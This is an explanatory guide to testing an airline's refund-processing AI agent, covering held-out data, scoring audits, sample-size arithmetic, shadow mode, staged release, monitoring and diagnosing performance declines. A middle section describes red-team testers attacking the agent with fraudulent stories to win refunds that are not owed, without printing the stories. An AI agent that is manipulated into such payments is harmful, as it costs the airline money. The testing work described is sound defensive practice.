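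In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting point and order of training. On ordinary photographs, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across models. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on altered ones.

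They found a similar effect in ten models that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on images from familiar cameras, and the smaller number of images from the new camera did not easily explain the extra variation. Two of the models matched their confidence to their accuracy almost equally well on the familiar cameras, but differed greatly in how well they did so on the new one.

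This problem differs from distribution shift that harms every model equally. If all 50 classifiers had lost the same amount of accuracy, the developer would need better training data or a different method. When some lose much more than others, the developer can also use harder tests to choose among the models it already has.

These were image classifiers, and refund agents may not show the same spread. But the airline has the same reason to compare its three versions under stress. D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test. In a *stratified* test, the airline would compare success on plain cancellations with success on altered itineraries. In a *shifted* test, it would use requests from a different source, such as another airline. In a *contrastive* test, it would change one detail of a request, such as the customer's name, and see whether the decision changed.

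If one version does clearly better, the developer should choose it and then measure its success on new requests, because tuning an agent to a set of test requests inflates its score on them.

### Hold out whole blocks

The developer has the airline's requests from January to August and a few hundred from each of three other airlines. Shuffling them all and setting aside a fifth for the final test would put related requests on both sides of the split, because one storm can produce 400 messages about the same cancelled flight, and an angry customer may write four times.

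Suppose 40% of the requests in a random test set closely resemble ones the developer used to improve the agent. If the agent gets 96% of these familiar requests right and 80% of the unfamiliar ones, it scores 86.4% overall, even though its success rate on unfamiliar requests is below the airline's minimum.

This type of mistake is common even in good research. In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, an update of their 2022 survey, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) found that 57% of 30 leading security papers used models trained on information that would not be available in practice. The figure rises to 73% if it includes papers where the problem was only partly present.

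The remedy is to hold out whole blocks of related requests. The airline's developer improves the agent using requests from January to June and reserves three blocks:

- *Later months.* Requests from July and August test whether the agent copes with changes over time, under the time-order rules described earlier.
- *New customers.* People who first wrote in July or August test whether it depends on familiar customers and their habits.
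- *Unseen airlines.* The other airlines' requests test whether it depends on one company's tickets and procedures.

The first two blocks overlap, because a new customer's request from July is also a later request. To separate the effect of a new customer from that of a later date, the developer compares the agent's accuracy on July requests from new and returning customers. If the agent gets 84% right for new customers and 89% for returning ones, the date alone can't explain the gap.

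The number of blocks (here, airlines) limits the claim as much as the number of requests does. Suppose the agent succeeds on 92%, 86% and 74% of requests at the three other airlines. The average is 84%, but with only three airlines, a 95% confidence interval for the average across all similar airlines runs from about 61% to 100%. Thousands more requests from the same three would barely narrow it, so the developer would still have little idea how the agent would do at a fourth.

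Chatrath and colleagues split their 750 cases at random, so their results apply to further cases from the same collection. A hospital with different records would need its own test. They require new held-out cases if the developer changes the agent after seeing the held-out results. The airline should do the same, so it keeps the August cases sealed until the developer has finished responding to the July results.

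### Audit the scoring

A scoring error can look like a failure to generalise. The airline's software scores each decision by comparing it with what staff did at the time, and staff sometimes made mistakes.

To measure the error, two experienced employees review 100 randomly chosen passes and 100 randomly chosen failures from the laboratory test. They don't see the software's verdict. They find that four of the passes were wrong and ten of the failures were right. The corrected success rate is

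0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.874

The 90% score was about 2.6 points too high, which is half the decline the study is meant to detect. If the scoring software makes different errors on the later requests, the comparison could show a decline that never happened or miss a real one. The employees should audit both groups of requests without knowing which group each request came from. In this example, they correct the answer key and the software, and the developer improves the agent until its corrected score reaches 90% before the study begins.

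Chatrath and colleagues recommend that someone independent of the test's author also check whether the agent can see the answers or take an unintended shortcut. For the airline, this person would look for old staff decisions in the booking notes.

### Choose the sample size

The airline wants to detect a fall from 90% in the laboratory to 85% on later requests. It chooses a 5% significance level, so it will wrongly report a difference one time in 20 if none exists. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of tasks needed in each group is approximately

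n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.90 and p₂ is 0.85. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. The result is about 680 independent tasks per group. Smaller declines require far more:

| Fall to detect | Tasks per group |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | about 200 |
| 90% to 85% | about 680 |
| 90% to 88% | about 3,800 |

The study needs many laboratory tasks as well as many later requests. With only the developer's original 200 laboratory tasks, its statistical power would never exceed about 65%, even with a million later requests, because the laboratory score would be too uncertain.

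Failing to detect a decline does not prove that the agent is good enough. To support its claim, the airline needs evidence that the agent's success rate on later requests is above 85%. That takes about 594 correct answers out of 680 (87.4%), which puts the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval just above 85%.

In Chatrath and colleagues' study, GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2% against a target of 76%, but it did not qualify because its lower limit was 72.5%. Only 46% of the study's review policies qualified when the researchers tuned them to hit a target exactly, compared with 95% when they aimed 5 points higher during development. The airline's agent should likewise score well above 85% before the airline spends money on the final test.

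#### Repeated runs are not new tasks

The developer might suggest running 136 tasks five times each, which also makes 680 runs. But if an agent misreads a request once, it will probably misread it again. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task and m is the number of runs per task, the equivalent number of independent tasks is

number of runs / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same task, the 680 runs provide only as much information as 200 independent tasks. Repeated runs help measure consistency, but they don't test the agent on new customers or tickets.

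The same formula applies to related requests. If 20 messages concern one cancelled flight, the airline should group them by flight in the analysis or include only one of the messages. Chatrath and colleagues give the same advice for cases that share a patient, customer, account or site.

#### Rare requests

About 2% of the airline's requests involve tickets for flights on several airlines. A random sample of 680 requests would include about 14 of them, too few to learn much. The airline instead randomly selects 100 of these requests and 580 of the others.

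The agent gets 528 of the ordinary requests right (91%) and 55 of the complicated ones (55%). Simply adding these up gives 583 out of 680, or 85.7%. But the complicated tickets make up 15% of the sample and only 2% of real requests. Weighting each group by its real share gives

0.98 × 91% + 0.02 × 55% = 90.3%

Without the weights, the airline would think the agent had barely met the limit. The larger sample of complicated tickets also shows that the agent should pass them to staff. This approach works only for rare kinds of ticket that the airline already knows about.

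### Give the attacker a budget

Fraud needs a separate test because the attacker chooses which requests to send. In Arp and colleagues' survey, more than half of the papers had at least a partial problem with how they defined the attacker.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends combining automated attacks with human testers. It also recommends recording whether the attacker is an insider, which tools the attacker can use, how far the attacker may deceive staff, and what counts as success. The airline hires three outside testers for 40 hours each. They know the published fare rules, may open 20 customer accounts, and can use their own software to generate stories. They attack a copy of the booking system that can't send real money. An attack succeeds if the agent approves a refund that isn't owed.

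The testers attempt 25 kinds of fraud and succeed with nine. The airline should report this as nine successes within 120 hours, not as a 36% fraud rate, because real fraudsters would repeat the nine that work.

The testing budget should also reflect what fraudsters could gain. At $100 an hour, the test costs $12,000. If a successful story could bring in $200 from each of 100 accounts before anyone noticed, it would be worth $20,000, and a fraudster could afford to search for longer than the testers. The airline can pay for more hours of testing or reduce the possible gain, for instance by sending similar stories to staff after the tenth claim.

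Once the developer has fixed the nine weaknesses, the testers get another 40 hours each to attack the repaired agent with new stories. Repeating the old ones would only show that the developer had fixed the agent's response to those stories.

### Run the agent in shadow mode

Held-out requests come from the past, but an agent can also be tested on live requests in *shadow mode*, where it proposes decisions but people decide what happens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from an A/B test, in which some users get the new system's decisions. For systems where safety matters, it recommends testing on held-out cases first, then in simulation, then in shadow mode, and then in a limited release.

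*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for small and medium-sized companies, calls shadow mode the most important discipline in its 90-day plan. Shadow mode can reveal missing data, fragile connections between systems, unnecessary handovers, and corrections that employees make without recording them. For example, staff may know that one partner's website often leaves the fare class blank and look it up elsewhere. The old records would show only the correct refund.

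The airline runs the agent in shadow mode on 1,000 requests and hides its proposals so that they don't influence staff. The agent and staff agree on 860 requests. A senior employee reviews the 140 disagreements and finds the agent right in 50 and staff right in 90. She also checks 100 of the agreements and finds two in which both were wrong, which suggests about 17 such cases among the 860.

The agent was therefore right in about 893 cases (89.3%) and staff in about 933 (93.3%). If the airline had treated every staff decision as correct, it would have estimated the agent's success rate at 86%.

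Shadow mode can't test a whole conversation because the agent's questions, such as a request for the wife's booking number, never reach the customer. The 89.3% therefore applies only to decisions the agent can make from the messages and records that staff obtained.

### Release it in stages

The agent has to act on real requests before the airline can see how customers respond to it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the developer freeze a version, test it, and then give it limited traffic and permissions, a step engineers call a canary release. The version becomes permanent only if it meets conditions set beforehand.

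The airline adopts these stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What staff check | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Propose decisions that nobody acts on | 1,000 requests | At least 870 correct |
| Approval | Propose decisions that staff approve or change | 500 requests, plus 50 planted errors | Staff catch at least 45 planted errors |
| Limited release | Pay up to $200 alone, for 5% of customers | All 500 requests in a month | At least 439 correct |
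| Wider release | Pay up to $200 alone, for half of customers | A random 500 a month | At least 439 correct in each of three months |

The required counts put the lower confidence limit above 85%. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would have about a 96% chance of passing the limited release.

The airline also sets a stopping rule in advance. It will stop the limited release if the agent pays the wrong person. It will also stop as soon as staff find the 62nd error, because the agent can then no longer get 439 answers right. Without a rule, managers who have announced the launch may be tempted to explain away each bad week.

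Restoring the old version does not bring back money that the agent has already paid. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* warns about such irreversible effects and suggests that, for agents that change records, shadow mode or human approval may be more suitable than live execution. The $200 cap limits the loss from 62 wrong payments to $12,400. The airline could also hold each payment for a day so that staff can cancel it.

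*The Integrator Advantage* lists autonomous payment among the uses that smaller companies should avoid. This is sensible for companies that can't check or recover payments. The case against a trial is weaker for small refunds with a cap, a delay and regular checks. Large refunds can stay in the approval stage permanently.

If the developer changes the agent during a stage, the count starts again. Otherwise the 500 results would come from two versions of the agent, only one of which will remain in use.

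### Monitor a random sample

After launch, the airline's staff check 500 of the agent's decisions each month, chosen at random. At a success rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. Comparing two months gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 6 points. The airline updates the results when an appeal changes the correct answer.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) also recommends regular expert inspection of the agent's logs and automatic alerts for patterns such as repeated failed steps. Alerts help staff find serious problems quickly, but the airline should keep the cases found this way out of its monthly estimate. They are not a random sample, and adding a new alert would make the agent appear to get worse.

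Frequent testing can also cause false alarms. If staff test each week's sample separately at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten weeks when nothing has changed. Using a 0.5% level for each test reduces that chance to about 5%, but real declines then take longer to detect.

### Diagnose a decline

Suppose the agent gets 90% of requests right in April and 76% in November. The developer updated the agent in September, and the requests have changed too. To find out how much each contributed, the airline runs both versions on both months' requests:

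| | April requests | November requests |
|---|---|---|
| April agent | 90% | 82% |
| November agent | 87% | 76% |

With the April agent, changing only the requests lowers success by 8 points. With the April requests, changing only the agent lowers it by 3. If the two effects simply added up, success would fall to 79%, but it falls to 76%. The remaining 3 points come from an interaction, which means that the update does more harm on the new requests than on the old ones. For instance, the new version might handle long emails badly, and long emails might have become more common.

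Because of the interaction, the airline's going back to the April agent would now recover 6 points (from 76% to 82%), not 3. The other 8 points would remain lost until the developer adapted the agent to the new requests.

Several methods can make such comparisons. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) cites the Oaxaca-Blinder method, which economists use to divide a gap between two groups into parts. When a new model replaces an old one, *TRACE* (2026) separates the effect of the new model from the effect of changed inputs. It measures the change in error on the original inputs, which corresponds to the April column.

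*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values, which average each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could occur. For the airline, this would attribute 9.5 points to the requests (the average of 8 and 11) and 4.5 to the update (the average of 3 and 6). Shapley values are convenient when there are many causes, but here they would hide the interaction that makes going back to the old agent more worthwhile.

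#### What changed in the requests?

The 8-point drop can come from a change in the mix of requests or from a change in the correct answers to the same kinds of request. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates these two causes by comparing performance on the kinds of input that occur in both periods.

In April, 80% of requests were plain cancellations and 20% were altered itineraries. The April agent got 95% of the cancellations and 70% of the altered itineraries right, for an overall success rate of 90%. By November, altered itineraries made up 40% of requests. At the old success rates, this new mix would have lowered overall success to 85%. But the April agent now got 92% of plain cancellations and 67% of altered itineraries right, which lowered overall success to 82%. So 5 points of the 8-point drop came from the change in mix, and 3 came from lower success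 within each kind of request, perhaps because of the voucher rule.

#### How certain is the diagnosis?

Each of the four figures is based on 680 separate requests, which is enough to show clearly the 8-point effect of the requests and the 6-point benefit of going back to the April agent. The 3-point interaction has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Detecting an interaction of that size with 80% power would take about 4,600 requests per figure. Running both agents on the same requests would reduce that number, because both would get the same result on most requests.

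The airline should also read the November agent's failures on the April requests. If its instructions contain the voucher rule, it will offer vouchers to customers who were owed cash in April. That counts as an error in the table but does no harm in November.

### Why old requests are hard to replay

The diagnosis requires the airline to run a new agent on old requests. This is straightforward if the agent makes one decision and cannot affect what it is given. Chatrath and colleagues could test many rules for human review on saved runs because review began only after the agent had finished. If a reviewer can interrupt the agent during a run, its later steps may change, and researchers have to run it again.

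The refund agent changes the booking system as it works. Suppose the April agent cancelled a booking before calculating the refund, and the November agent calculates the refund first. The saved records show the booking only as it was after cancellation, so they don't include what the November agent would have seen. The airline therefore needs a copy of the booking system that it can reset to its state before each request, as well as someone to play the customer.

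Even a faithful copy may not give the same result twice, and Huo and colleagues note that current testing software offers little help with replaying failures. The airline should therefore first rerun the April agent on the April requests. If it scores 85% instead of the 90% recorded in April, something about the replay lowered the score by about 5 points and may have distorted the other replayed scores too.

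Some of November's difficult requests may also exist because customers learned which stories the April agent accepted. In the table, their effect would still be part of the 8 points from the requests.

### Match the cost to the claim

A check takes an employee 15 minutes and costs the airline $10, or $20 if a senior employee does it. The main parts of the study then cost:

| Evidence | Cost | What it can support |
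|---|---|---|
| 200 laboratory tasks | $2,000 | Success on tidy messages, to within about 4 points |
| 680 laboratory tasks and 680 later requests | $13,600 | Whether success at this airline fell by 5 points or more |
| 120 hours of attacks | $12,000 | Which frauds skilled testers can find with that budget |
| Shadow mode, with 240 senior checks | $4,800 | Success on live requests that need no conversation |
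| 500 checks a month after launch | $5,000 a month | Success in actual use, under the current limits |

A single successful run would cost far less and could show that the agent can process a refund. But, as Kapoor and colleagues warn about case studies, it would provide little evidence of what happens in a typical attempt.

The later requests, attacks and shadow mode cost $30,400 together. At 10,000 requests a month, an unnoticed 5-point decline would cause 500 extra mistakes. If each mistake costs the airline $60, the decline would cost $30,000 a month, about as much as the study. An airline with 200 requests a month would have only ten extra mistakes, costing $600 a month, and would need more than four years to recover the cost of the study. That airline would do better to have staff approve every refund and make no claim about how the agent performs alone.

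The airline does not have to repeat the whole study after every change. Chatrath and colleagues recommend recalculating from existing results if only the target or the cost of review changes. If the definition of success changes, researchers can rescore the saved runs, provided the logs contain the information the new definition requires. If the model, tools or customers change materially, researchers have to run the agent again. This applies even when a new model has the same benchmark score as the old one, because equal scores don't guarantee equal behaviour on the airline's requests.
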